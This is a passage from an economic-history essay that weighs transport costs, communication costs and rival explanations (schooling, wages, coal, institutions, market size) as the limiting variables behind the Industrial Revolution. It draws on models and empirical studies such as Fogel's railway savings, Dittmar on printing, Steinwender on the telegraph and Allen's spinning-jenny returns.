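Delventhal (2017), in *The Globe as a Network*, tested the idea on the whole world. He divided the land into 2,249 squares, each three degrees across, and gave each a farming potential based on its soil and vegetation. Transport costs between squares depend on rivers, coasts and mountains, and determine how easily people trade and migrate and how fast ideas spread.

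The model has a threshold. Delventhal summarises in one number how much people everywhere benefit from one another through trade and shared ideas, and cheaper transport raises that number. What happens next depends on whether the benefits of extra people outweigh the crowding they cause:

- If crowding is stronger, no fall in transport costs can start lasting growth.
- If the two balance exactly, growth starts once the number passes a critical value.
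- If the benefits are stronger, cheap transport can start growth, but so can a large enough population or stock of ideas, even while transport is expensive.

Transport is therefore the only way into growth in just one of the three cases, and that case needs an exact balance.

Delventhal's simulation started in AD 1000 and lowered transport costs in two stages. By 1500, land transport costs had fallen to 90 per cent of their original level and water transport costs to 60 per cent. Costs then stayed constant until 1750, after which both fell steadily to 20 per cent by 2000. In the simulation, growth was slow for eight centuries and took off around 1800, with Europe in the lead.

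The date of the simulated take-off is weaker evidence than it seems, because Delventhal chose the size of the falls in transport costs so that population and income would roughly follow the historical record, and he restarted the falls fifty years before the take-off. He also assumed that the world of AD 1000 was in a steady state, where population and income stay constant unless something outside the model changes, and transport costs were the main thing he changed. The simulation shows that cheaper transport could have produced a take-off, but not that the world would have stagnated without it or that another cause would explain the take-off less well. It also can't test whether growth made transport cheaper, because the model takes the falls in transport costs as given.

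Some of the assumed falls in transport costs also fit the historical record poorly. Real freight rates for American tobacco and rice fell by more than 40 per cent between about 1715 and 1770, a period mostly within the pause. The model also assumes that land transport became cheaper at the same rate everywhere after 1750, but Bogart (2018) reports in *Clio on speed* that inland freight costs in India, China and Japan fell only when railways arrived.

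The simulation does better on where growth began. In it, Europe leads because so much of the continent lies near water, and water transport improved first. The model accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in income per person among ten world regions in 1800. It then predicts too little growth in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and too rapid a catch-up with Europe in the rest of the world.

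### Song China and the question of haulage

The hardest case for the transport account is Song China (960–1279), which Kelly chose as a test. Its waterways brought a surge in commerce, but no industrial revolution followed, either under the dynasty or in the next five centuries. If Kelly is right that China crossed the critical density, crossing it is not enough for a lasting change in growth. Transport might still be necessary, and some other shortage might have limited growth once markets had joined.

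China had long periods of peace after the Mongol conquest ended the Song dynasty, and it still had its canals, so the conquest doesn't seem to explain why transport failed to trigger a jump in growth there. Transport could still be a sufficient cause if, as in Delventhal's model, the threshold depends on links across the whole world rather than within one country. But that argument requires a figure for the world's critical value, which only his calibrated model supplies.

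Szabo would answer that China had cheap boats but expensive porters, so mines away from water were too expensive to use. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz disputed the idea of a decisive European lead, comparing estimates of land transport capacity per person in Germany and northern India around 1800. His comparison is a reason not to assume that all of Asia relied on porters. It does not settle the matter, because Szabo's argument concerns the price of hauling coal a few miles in north-western Europe. Germany as a whole does not represent that region well, nor does northern India represent China.

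The evidence that regions differed in how much their transport improved is better than the evidence that they differed at the start. Bogart finds that inland transport got cheaper and faster from the 1700s in north-western Europe and the United States, and suggests that India, China and Japan did not improve their roads and waterways to the same degree. Horses alone do not explain the differences within Europe. In 1760 travel in France was half as fast as in Britain, and by the end of the Napoleonic Wars Britain had nearly three times as much waterway for its area. Investment in routes set Britain apart in that comparison.

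Geography influenced where people gathered. *Transport Corridors* (Elis, Haber and Horrillo, 2023) estimates how far people could move a ton of goods from over 50,000 points around the world with eighteenth-century boats and waggons. Around 1700, 81 per cent of the Old World's urban population lived on the 10 per cent of land that was in large, fertile areas with good transport and a natural harbour. This supports Smith on the location of cities. But the rivers and harbours had been there for thousands of years, so they cannot explain why growth changed when it did.

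### Fogel and the railways

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been without railways. His method, the social saving, multiplies the traffic that railways carried by the extra cost of sending it some other way:

social saving = (P_w − P_r) × Q_r

P_w is the price per ton-mile by the older means of transport, P_r is the price by rail, and Q_r is the number of ton-miles carried by rail. If railways carried a billion ton-miles at 1 cent each, and boats and waggons would have charged 3 cents, the saving is $20 million.

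According to Bogart, Fogel and Albert Fishlow estimated that US national income would have been only 3 or 4 per cent lower without railways in 1860 or 1890. A similar calculation for England and Wales in 1865 gives a gain of about 4 per cent of national income from lower fares and freight charges. British income was growing at nearly 2 per cent a year, so without railways the country would have reached the same income roughly two years later. Railways were not indispensable, because canals, ships and waggons could have done most of their work at a bearable cost.

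Where the alternatives were worse, the savings were larger. They came to about a quarter of output in Argentina, Mexico and Brazil by 1910–13.

Fogel's calculation removes only one transport technology, so it does not rule out transport as a whole. Bogart estimated the contribution of all overland transport in Britain between 1700 and 1860 by multiplying the sector's productivity growth, 1.59 per cent a year, by its 6 per cent share of national income. This gives about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, or just under a fifth of Britain's productivity growth, which by his reckoning is as much as textiles or iron contributed. But British output growth rose by about 1.4 percentage points after 1781, so the direct effect of transport accounts for only about a fourteenth of that increase.

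Critics object that social savings calculations leave out how, without railways, extra traffic would have clogged roads and canals and raised their prices. The calculations also omit the demand that railways created for iron, and the gains when firms cluster in cities. Market-access studies are meant to capture more of these effects by using land values, which rise when a place becomes more profitable for any reason. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated in 2016 that American farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value in 1890 without railways. This would have cost 3.22 per cent of national output, compared with Fogel's 2.7 per cent for the same kind of loss. The increase looks modest partly because all the income from farmland came to only 5.35 per cent of output, so no estimate based on it could be higher.

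That ceiling does not cover factories. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later studied American manufacturing and found much larger gains, because railways expanded production in places where an extra worker or machine added more than it cost. Their result weakens Fogel's claim that railways mattered little. But they estimated how much railways raised the level of output, not whether railways caused a lasting change in its growth rate.

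## Could the cost of communication have been the limiting variable?

Only one brewer can burn a given ton of coal, but any number of brewers can use the same method of saving coal, which is why economists call ideas non-rival. This makes the cost of communication a more plausible explanation than the cost of freight for a change in the growth rate.

If ten isolated villages each discover one improvement a year, worth 0.1 per cent of output to anyone who uses it, each village grows by 0.1 per cent a year. Once they share their discoveries, all ten grow by about 1 per cent a year from then on. Cheaper carts would raise their output once, but would not permanently raise their growth rate.

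The example assumes that the villages discover different things and that discoveries don't get harder. In Jones's model of research, where they do get harder, connecting the villages works like hiring more researchers. Growth jumps, then falls back towards a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, but technology stays at a higher level than it would have reached without the connection.

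Until the telegraph, a message usually travelled with a person, on the same roads and ships as goods. The turnpikes and canals that made freight cheaper also helped ideas spread, so historians can't easily separate the effect of cheaper freight on growth from the effect of easier communication.

### Language, seeds and journals

In 1998 Hanson called general language arguably the most important recent step in evolution. Animals have impressive skills but can barely describe them to one another, whereas people could spread a new tool or a new way of organising a group. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, similarly notes that a coronavirus particle can't pass a useful mutation to particles around the world, but a person can pass on a useful idea. Bentley and O’Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, count language as the first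 major tipping point in human culture and the storage of information outside the brain as the second.

Hanson later gave language a smaller role. In *A History Of Foom*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he looks for the key change behind each of the three historical jumps in growth. For the first people, he thinks it was the ability to copy behaviour reliably, which let useful habits accumulate. Language helped but "may not have been essential". He attributes the farming jump to long-distance trade in seeds and animals, which carry an innovation inside them, so buyers didn't need to learn how they were bred. He credits the industrial jump to networks of specialists, and notes that the first burst of productivity came on farms, where amateur scientists experimented and reported the results through journals and meetings to farmers with similar crops.

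This is the most ambitious of the communication accounts because it uses one variable to explain all three transitions. But Hanson admits that many changes came at about the same time at each transition. He picks the one he thinks enabled the others, without measuring the cost of sharing innovations or saying how low it had to fall. In Overcoming Bias' *The Growth Groove Game*, he notes that some foragers already traded over long distances, and some lived in dense settlements beside rich fisheries. He recognizes that settled, dense living could therefore have been crucial to farming only if it had to pass a threshold first.

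One candidate for such a level comes from archaeology. Overcoming Bias' *Growth Mode Jump Example* describes a paper in Science that simulated social learning on computers. A lone group's skills tend to decay as each generation copies the last imperfectly, and complex skills survive only if groups meet often enough to learn from one another. Art, ornaments and advanced tools became established in western Eurasia about 45,000 years ago, but many of them had appeared in southern Africa about 90,000 years ago and then vanished. Genetic estimates suggest that Europe 45,000 years ago was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa was when such behaviour first appeared there.

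This account has a variable, a rough critical value and a mechanism, but growth did not change as expected. Hanson notes that the human population did not clearly grow faster until farming began, about 35,000 years after the change in Eurasia.

The timing fits better for industry. Around 1750, scientific journals began doubling in number every 15 years. Before then, journals and scientific societies had doubled only about every 30 years, according to figures that Hanson cites. Specialist communication was therefore speeding up a few decades before British output did, although it started from very little.

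### Mokyr's access costs

The economic historian Joel Mokyr developed the argument about specialists in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). He distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. People can find a good technique by luck, but they have trouble improving it or adapting it to new uses if nobody understands it. Mokyr argued that earlier bursts of invention petered out for this reason, and that growth continued after 1800 because inventors could draw on a growing body of useful knowledge about nature.

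A person who needs knowledge that someone else already has must first find it. Mokyr called the money, time and effort this takes the **access cost**. He argued that this cost fell in eighteenth-century Europe as publishers produced encyclopedias and technical drawings, lecturers toured the provinces, and manufacturers met natural philosophers in clubs such as the Lunar Society of Birmingham.

The argument could explain why Song China's commercial boom faded and Britain's did not, which wider markets alone can't. It also fits the ten villages, with the addition that understanding keeps discoveries from getting harder too quickly. But an access cost combines the price of books, the speed of the post, the quality of indexes and the willingness of experts to talk, and Mokyr gave neither a single measure of it nor a critical value. France had the most famous encyclopedia of the age, so low access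 costs can't by themselves explain why Britain industrialised first. Mokyr attributed part of Britain's lead to its skilled craftsmen, who could turn what they learned into working machines.

### Learning by imitation

A craftsman's skill is hard to write down. Kelly assumes that people acquire it only by copying someone they know. Each learner imitates the ablest person within reach from the previous generation and usually falls short. The average shortfall is μ and its spread is σ, both measured on a logarithmic scale. If N innovators belong to the same network, average skill grows in each generation by approximately

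g = (1.48 √(ln N) − 0.62)σ − μ

The part in brackets is the number of standard deviations by which the best of N people exceeds the average. It rises slowly with N. But growth is what the best person adds minus what imitation loses, so a small rise in the first amount can turn decline into progress. The table uses the illustrative values σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.4.

| Innovators in contact | Change in average skill per generation |
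|---|---|
| 1,000 | −7% |
| 10,000 | −1% |
| 100,000 | +4% |
| 1 million | +9% |
| 1 billion | +21% |

With these values, a network needs about 17,000 innovators just to keep its skills. The number rises steeply with the difficulty of the craft. Kelly calculates that 395 people are enough if μ is three times σ, but 1.8 million are needed if μ is five times σ. A society that loses people or contacts can therefore lose techniques.

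The suddenness comes from the network. Kelly simulated 1,024 towns scattered over a square, where towns that trade more are more likely to share techniques. When the volume of trade between neighbouring towns rose by 40 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.7, the largest connected group grew from a tenth of the towns to eight-tenths. If each town has 100 innovators, that is a rise from about 10,000 innovators to 82,000. With the values in the table, skill then goes from shrinking by about 1 per cent a generation to growing by nearly 4 per cent.

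This is the most complete threshold account of communication. It improves on Kelly's earlier model of trade because the rate of progress jumps, and not only output. The spurt may still fade as crafts become more exacting, as steel-making is more exacting than iron-smelting. Growth of 4 per cent a generation is also slow, at less than 0.2 per cent a year, and Kelly does not estimate σ or μ from history.

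Kelly mentions a surge of innovation in eighteenth-century England as turnpikes and canals spread, and a rise in patenting near the Erie Canal after it opened. Both fit the model, but neither shows that communication was the cause, since cheaper freight or a larger population can produce the same increase in innovation.

### Larger organisations

Communication also lets people divide up knowledge. *Organizing Growth* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2007) models workers who meet problems of varying rarity. Each worker learns to solve the common ones and passes the rest to an expert, who passes the rarest to a higher expert. If hearing about one problem takes a fraction h of an expert's time, the expert can take on 1/h problems. When h is lower, an expert can use rare knowledge on more problems, so people learn more of it.

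An economy can't grow forever by adding experts to an existing technology, because each new layer deals with rarer problems. In the model, lasting growth comes from a second assumption, that deep expertise in an old technology helps people to invent the next one. When the old technology has little left to give, everyone switches and the hierarchy starts again from the bottom. The average growth rate per period is

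growth = (g/λ) × [ln(λ/c) + ((τ − 1)/τ) × ln(1/h)]

Here g measures how much old expertise helps new inventions, λ how quickly problems become rare, c the cost of learning, and τ the number of periods between new technologies. The next table uses the values in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's example (g = 0.08, λ = 1.5, c = 1).

| Share of an expert's time per problem (h) | Periods between new technologies | Growth per period |
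|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 3.2% |
| 0.6 | 26 | 4.8% |

In this model, lowering the communication cost h permanently raises the growth rate. The model also has a critical value of h, below which organisations form. With these parameter values, nobody forms one at h = 0.99, but the first layer of experts appears when h falls slightly further. Growth barely changes at that point, because ln(1/h) is close to zero when h is close to 1. The model therefore gives more support to the claim that communication affects the growth rate than to the claim that it does so suddenly.

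It also implies that if buyers can't tell an expert from a charlatan, the market for advice collapses, people stop learning, and growth falls to zero, however easy it is to communicate.

### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press for movable type in Mainz around 1450, and over the next fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared 495 European cities, of which 135 had a press by 1500. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew about 21 per cent more than similar cities without them. They had shown no clear growth advantage in the century before.

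Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of a press. The method of casting type was a trade secret that Gutenberg's former apprentices carried outwards, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses first. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth before printing but did afterwards. Dittmar's estimate is that a press made a city grow about 78 per cent more over the century, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to a tripling. Distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg gave no significant effect, which makes a coincidence less likely.

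Almost all of the gain went to ports. In a sample of cities with continuous records, ports with presses grew about four times as much as they otherwise would have, while the effect inland was too small to distinguish from zero. Dittmar attributes this to printed manuals of commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, which were most useful to merchants with cheap water transport. Only 16 ports in that sample had presses, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if printing raised growth mainly where transport was already cheap, neither the cost of communication nor the cost of transport was the limiting variable on its own.

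The study can't show that printing made Europe as a whole grow faster. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and a city with a press may have drawn them from other places. Dittmar reports that economists have found no effect of printing on productivity or income in whole economies. Mokyr ranked the press among the most important inventions for reducing access costs but thought its overall effect was small. One reason may be that books were expensive to move. Sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

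The printing cities' advantage was also mostly a gain in level rather than in growth rate. The advantage was 0.19 on a logarithmic scale by 1600 and 0.30 by 1800, so nearly two-thirds of it came in the first century. Sustained industrial growth began almost three hundred years after book prices fell.

Printing itself spread by imitation, as in Kelly's model, which suggests why books were not enough. Most of those who set up presses before 1500 were Germans who had trained in Mainz or learned from people who had. The first known published instructions for casting type appeared in 1540.

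### News at the speed of electricity

The telegraph gives a cleaner test because it sped up messages but not ships. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) examines the first lasting transatlantic cable, which opened on 28 July 1866. Four earlier attempts had failed, so cotton merchants could not have planned for the date. Steinwender collected cotton prices, shipments and news from New York and Liverpool newspapers for 604 working days, half before the cable opened and half after.

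| | Before the cable | After the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news | 10 working days | 1.3 working days |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, per pound | 2.56 pence | 1.65 pence |
| Cotton shipped per day | 460 bales | 632 bales |

After the transatlantic cable connected New York and Liverpool, the average price gap between the two markets fell by 35 per cent and its variance by 93 per cent. Before the cable, a New York merchant had to guess what Liverpool's mills would pay from news that was ten days old, and sometimes shipped too little. Variations in the weather, which changed how quickly steamships carried news, provided a further check. In the year before the cable, the gap also narrowed when a fast steamship brought fresh news, and in the year after, it widened when the cable broke.

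Steinwender puts the gain from the transatlantic telegraph at 8 per cent of the value of American cotton exports, which is large for the cotton trade but small for an economy. Cotton made up about half of US exports, so if exports were 6 per cent of US output, the gain was about a quarter of 1 per cent of output, well below Fogel's estimate for the railways. It was also a one-time rise in output rather than a rise in the growth rate, since better news about prices helped merchants send cotton to the right place but did not spread new techniques.

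Other effects of the telegraph may have been larger. Wache (2023) estimates that cables more than doubled the flow of capital from Britain to the places they reached. The study uses the ruggedness of the seabed to separate the effect of a cable from the reasons for laying it. Steinwender mentions an argument that the telegraph helped production techniques move between countries. Such transfers would be closer to a cause of faster growth, but she can't test the argument with only two years of data.

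### Baldwin's three costs

Richard Baldwin, who helped develop the model in which industry gathers in North, later argued in *The Great Convergence* (2016) that the costs of moving goods, ideas and people had limited the world economy in turn. He argues that all three costs were once high, which kept production close to consumers.

From about 1820, steam made goods cheap to move. Factories could sell to the world, but ideas remained expensive to move, so industry and invention gathered in a few countries. The share of world income going to the seven large rich economies now called the G7 rose from about a fifth in 1820 to about two-thirds by 1990. Then cheap communication let companies run factories abroad and send their know-how there. The G7's share had fallen below half by the mid-2010s, as manufacturing moved to China and a few other developing countries. The cost of moving people is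 now the constraint, because much work still requires workers to be in the same place. Baldwin expects better video links and remotely operated robots to lower that cost.

In Baldwin's sequence, once one cost falls far enough, another becomes the limit. This explains why cheap freight after 1820 made the world less equal while cheap communication after 1990 made it more equal, which no single cost can explain. The sequence is weaker as a threshold account, because Baldwin chose the order of the three costs knowing the outcome, and he doesn't say how low one must fall before the next takes over. It also mainly predicts where people make things, not how fast the world economy grows.

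### The internet as a test

A three-minute telephone call from New York to London cost about $245 in 1930 and $3 in 1990, at 1990 prices. By 2020 it cost almost nothing over the internet. The share of the world's people who were online rose from less than 0.1 per cent to about 60 per cent between 1990 and 2020. If the cost of communication had still been holding growth back, a fall this large should have produced an obvious rise in growth.

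Growth in the richest countries did not speed up for long. US output per hour rose by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.5 per cent from 1973 to 1995, nearly 3 per cent for the next decade, and about 1.5 per cent from then until the pandemic. Productivity growth in western Europe and Japan was slower after 1990 than in the decades before.

One reply is that the gains went to poorer countries, as Baldwin's account implies. Similarly, in the earlier model of North and South, better communication does not affect North's growth once all the inventors are in North.

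The world totals give this reply some support. World output grew about as fast from 2000 to 2019 as from 1970 to 1990, but population grew more slowly, and growth in output per person rose from about 1.6 per cent a year to about 2.4 per cent. It is unclear how much of that increase came from communication. China's reforms began in 1978, and its economy was growing fast long before many Chinese people had a telephone or internet access. Catch-up growth also ends when poorer countries have nothing left to copy from richer ones, so it can't be a lasting transition to faster growth for the world.

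Another reply is that cheaper communication raised the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate. The American figures fit this fairly well. Ten years of growth at nearly 3 per cent instead of 1.5 leave output per hour about 15 per cent higher than it would have been. But the burst also owed much to cheaper computers and better-run shops and warehouses, so 15 per cent is a generous estimate of communication's contribution. Jones's model also predicts a temporary burst when ideas get harder to find, and this pattern counts against the hope that cheaper communication alone can keep growth high.

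Another possibility is that communication was no longer the scarce input in rich countries, perhaps because nobody had more time to read what had become free. Kelly's equation suggests something similar without relying on limited attention. In the illustration above, going from 10,000 connected innovators to 100,000 turns decline into growth, but a tenfold increase from a million would add only about 4 percentage points per generation. By 1990, engineers in rich countries already belonged to very large networks through journals, conferences and jobs in big companies. *Idea Flows, Economic Growth, and Trade* (Alvarez, Buera and Lucas, 2013) finds a similar pattern in a model where people learn from those they do business with. Cutting a country off from trade greatly damages its long-term productivity, but smaller trade costs have only moderate effects.

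These replies can be used to defend the claim that communication costs limited growth in 1750, because a variable may be scarce in one century and plentiful in another. But the eighteenth-century claim then needs its own evidence. The two best studies of earlier falls in communication costs found migration to printing cities and a better-run cotton trade, but neither found a lasting rise in the growth rate of a whole economy.

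## How do other explanations of the Industrial Revolution compare?

Many economists and historians think that transport and communication had little to do with what held growth back. They have pointed instead to schooling, wages, coal, land, property law and the guilds. Several of their explanations have a sharper critical value than those based on transport and communication, but these values come from models and nobody has measured them.

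### Schooling that pays only when methods change

Galor's explanation of falling birth rates, that new technology made education more valuable, comes from a model he built with David Weil. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) starts from an argument about farmers. Children can learn farming methods that never change by watching their parents, so school is worth little to them. If the methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and educated children are better at judging which new methods to try.

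In the model, a slow rise in population can change growth abruptly, because parents pay for no schooling until technology improves faster than a critical rate. The rate of improvement depends on the number of people, as in Kremer's model, and on how much schooling they have had. If the critical rate is 5 per cent per generation, progress can rise from 1 per cent to 4.9 per cent over thousands of years of slow population growth while parents still pay for no schooling. At 5.1 per cent, parents buy a little. Their children raise progress to 6 per cent, which makes more schooling worth buying, and so on until progress and schooling both settle at much higher levels.

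Faster progress also makes people richer, and at first they have more children. Later, the cost of educating each child outweighs this effect and families shrink. In England, births per 1,000 women of childbearing age fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in 1901–10.

British growth had already picked up by about 1780, but people born in England and Wales in 1801–05 still had only 2.3 years of schooling on average, compared with 5.2 for those born in 1852–56. Schooling may therefore explain why growth lasted, but this account has to use population to explain why it started. Mokyr and Voth (2009), in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, doubt that population was the cause. Economies did not grow faster in Europe's more populous countries, and Britain's population had barely grown in the half-century before 1750. China's rose from 130 million in 1650 to 420 million in 1850 without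 an industrial revolution. If ideas crossed borders, the population that matters is larger than one country's, but then population can't explain why Britain went first.

The critical population also depends on an assumption that could easily be wrong. Galor and Weil point out that growth would take off even with a constant population if more advanced technology made schooling more valuable, regardless of how slowly technology was advancing.

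### A technology that waits until it is profitable

The economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, leave schooling out. In their model, people can make the same good in two ways. Farms need land, labour and capital, whereas factories need only labour and capital. Since the amount of land is fixed, population growth absorbs every improvement in farming, and wages stay flat. Factories open when

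A > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

Here A is the productivity of factories, w is the wage, r is the cost of renting capital, and θ is capital's share of a factory's costs, which Hansen and Prescott set at 0.4. The right-hand side is the cost of making one unit of output if A were 1. While everybody farms, w and r stay constant, so the right-hand side does too. If A grows steadily, it must eventually exceed the right-hand side, and Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable".

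In Hansen and Prescott's model, growth speeds up as factories overtake farms, as it does in the bakery example when machines gradually overtake hand baking. They assume that farm productivity grows by 3 per cent per 35-year generation and factory productivity by 52 per cent. Once factories become profitable, farming's share of the economy's labour and capital falls below 1 per cent in three generations.

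The model's weak point is that A, the productivity of factories, grows before anybody uses them. At 52 per cent per generation, factories five centuries before the crossing would have been about a 390th as productive as at the crossing, and the model does not explain who was improving them. Mokyr and Voth add that when British growth picked up, farming and industry improved at similar rates by some measures, and that a model of the whole world cannot predict which country would industrialise first.

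Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, applied the model to English records from 1245 to 1845. They conclude that the transition could hardly have come much earlier. The productivity of the old methods peaked around the fifteenth century and then stagnated for three hundred years, which gave the new methods time to catch up. But there are no records of how productive factories would have been before they existed, so they chose a series for A that first crosses the threshold in 1745. Because they put that date into the model, it cannot count as evidence for the model.

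### One machine in two countries

Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, starts his explanation with the spinning jenny, which the Lancashire weaver James Hargreaves invented in the mid-1760s. A spinning wheel made one thread at a time and cost about a shilling. A jenny with 24 spindles ran them all off one wheel and cost about 70 shillings. Buying one meant spending more on equipment to save labour, and in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), Allen asks where that was worthwhile.

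Most spinners were women who worked part-time at home. Allen takes a typical spinner to have done the equivalent of 100 full days a year. If the jenny tripled her output per hour, she could spin the same amount of yarn in 33 days and save 67. He assumes that a jenny lasted ten years and that its yearly upkeep cost a tenth of its price. The rate of return r is the interest rate at which ten years of savings just repay the price:

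J = Σ (wΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, for t = 1 to 10

J is the price of the jenny, w the daily wage, ΔL the number of days saved each year and m the yearly upkeep.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's daily wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Labour saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Upkeep per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
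| Net saving per year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

The spinning jenny's net saving repaid its price in about two and a half years in England but took nearly nine in France, by which time the machine was almost worn out. Other investments returned about 15 per cent, so the jenny was well worth buying in England and a poor investment in France. Allen tried nine combinations of hours and output. The English return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent, and the French return reached 15 per cent in only one case.

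His formula also implies that, on these assumptions, a jenny had to cost less than about 223 days' wages to return 15 per cent. The English price was well below that figure and the French price was well above it.

The spread of the jenny fits the calculation. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories. French officials had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted it, so ignorance of the machine does not explain the gap. Allen also thinks the calculation explains why the jenny was invented in Britain. Developing it cost perhaps £500, which was worth spending only where spinners would buy the machine. The Dutch also had high wages, but they had no cotton industry to buy it.

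Allen explains steam power in a similar way. Early engines burned enormous amounts of coal, so they paid first where coal was cheap.

In this account, each machine has its own critical value, which changes as engineers improve the machine, but the economy as a whole has no critical value. If hundreds of machines became profitable at different times, growth would speed up gradually.

### Were English spinners well paid?

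Allen took both wages from the travel writer Arthur Young, who recorded what wool spinners earned in the late 1780s. He thought the English figure was somewhat low, because spinners had earned 8 to 10 pence a day shortly before.

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider disagreed in 2019. They collected records of spinners' pay from the late sixteenth century to the early nineteenth, and concluded that spinning was badly paid and that its wages had not risen much before the jenny appeared. If spinners earned 4 pence a day instead of 6.25, the return on an English jenny would drop from 38 per cent to 17, hardly better than the return on other investments.

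Spinners' wage rates are hard to establish partly because they were paid by the amount they spun. Weekly earnings ranged from two to five shillings. Allen interprets two shillings as pay for two days' work at a good wage, but it could also be pay for a full week at a low one. Records that don't give the hours are consistent with both interpretations.

Historians also disagree about builders' wages. Allen uses them in his wider comparison, which finds that the ratio of wages to the cost of capital was up to two and a half times as high in England as in France. Judy Stephenson found in 2018 that London contractors kept part of the daily rates that historians had taken for wages, so the men received 20 to 30 per cent less. Allen's series comes from southern England in general, and a correction of that size would narrow his gap but not close it.

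*The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, 2011) keeps Allen's wage figures but recalculates the returns on the assumption that a spinner would work as many hours as before. In Allen's calculation, she buys an expensive machine and uses it only 33 days a year. Yet Allen himself writes that spinners bought jennies "to increase their production and thus their earnings". If she still worked 100 days a year and sold three times as much yarn at the old price, her return would be about 139 per cent in England and 53 per cent in France.

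With that change, the critical price rises from 223 days' wages to about 670, and the jenny's price in both countries is well below that. Yarn would have become cheaper as jennies spread, but even if its price had halved, the return in France would still have been about 18 per cent.

I would not expect French spinners to ignore such a return without a reason.

French spinners may have been unable to pay 311 days' wages up front for a jenny. The jenny does show how relative prices can create a critical value, but whether France was above or below that value depends on what spinners did with the time they saved.

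### Coal and American land

In Hansen and Prescott's model, factories end the shortage of land because they don't use land. Real factories needed fuel, cotton and food for their workers, and before coal nearly all of these came from the land. Pomeranz argued that Europe and China were about equally short of timber and good soil in the eighteenth century, and that Europe escaped this shortage through luck in two ways. British coal replaced firewood that would have required huge areas of forest, and American land supplied cotton, sugar and timber.

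*Culture, Coal, Colonies, Computation*, an MIT student's essay on these debates, cites the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimate that a coal miner produced about 13 terajoules of energy a year and a farm worker about 0.1. One miner therefore supplied as much energy as about 130 farm workers, and the mine took up very little land.

In Pomeranz's argument, the limiting variable is land, and the critical point comes when an economy needs more food, fuel and fibre than its land can grow. The argument explains why British growth did not stop at that point, but not why it had begun. Coal had always been in the ground, so its presence does not explain why people learned to use it in so many ways. China also had plenty of coal, but most of it was in the north-west, far from the textile districts of the lower Yangtze, so the cost of transport matters here too.

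Galor and Weil include American land in their own account. Grain imports and emigration eased the pressure on Europe's land in the nineteenth century, after incomes had begun to rise but before families got smaller.

### Parliament and property

Institutional accounts usually begin with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown. On this view, investors put money into new ventures once they no longer feared that the king would take the proceeds. Because the revolution was abrupt, this account doesn't need a critical value, but it has to explain why growth picked up only about ninety years later.

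Some versions stress inventors' rights. Mokyr and Voth describe a model by Charles Jones in which better enforcement of those rights was the most important single cause of the take-off. Hargreaves's case fits this explanation poorly. Mobs broke into his house and destroyed his jenny, then attacked his new premises and destroyed more. His lawyer told him he could not enforce his patent because he had sold jennies before taking it out. He still kept building them. One inventor's case can't refute a theory about a whole economy, but secure property rights did little to bring about the machine that began the mechanisation of cotton.

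### Larger markets and rival towns

In some models, market size plays the main role, so they are closer to the transport story. If a machine costs £1,000 to install and saves a shilling on each piece of cloth, its owner has to sell 20,000 pieces to recover the money. In a model by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, a country can industrialise profitably only when its home market is large enough to cover such costs. Mokyr and Voth object that factories were cheap to set up before the late nineteenth century. The large fixed costs were in canals, roads and harbours, which Britain paid for without much trouble.

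Goodfriend and McDermott (1995), in *Early Development*, attribute the threshold to learning instead. A growing population lets people specialise and gives producers a wider choice of specialised parts and tools. Eventually this makes deliberate innovation possible, and from then on productivity grows whether or not the population does. Their model therefore has a source of growth that continues after markets have joined, which Kelly's account of Song China lacked. Cheaper transport could have the same effect as more people, as in Kelly's model of linked towns. But Song China had large markets, which again raises the question of why learning did not sustain growth there.

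Desmet and Parente (2009), in *The Evolution of Markets and the Revolution of Industry*, argue that larger markets lead to larger firms, which have more to gain from a better process. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, conclude that market size is not enough to explain why England industrialised nearly two centuries before China. They add to the explanation the craftsmen who expected new machines to cut their earnings, and the guilds that organised them.

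Suppose a new loom would lower weavers' earnings by a fifth. In an isolated town, the guild protects its members by banning the loom. Now suppose a neighbouring town adopts it, sells cheaper cloth and could take a third of the guild's customers. The ban now costs the weavers more than the loom would, so they have reason to give it up. The critical value in this example is reached when rivals can take a fifth of the guild's customers. A better road between the towns could bring that point closer without making either market much larger.

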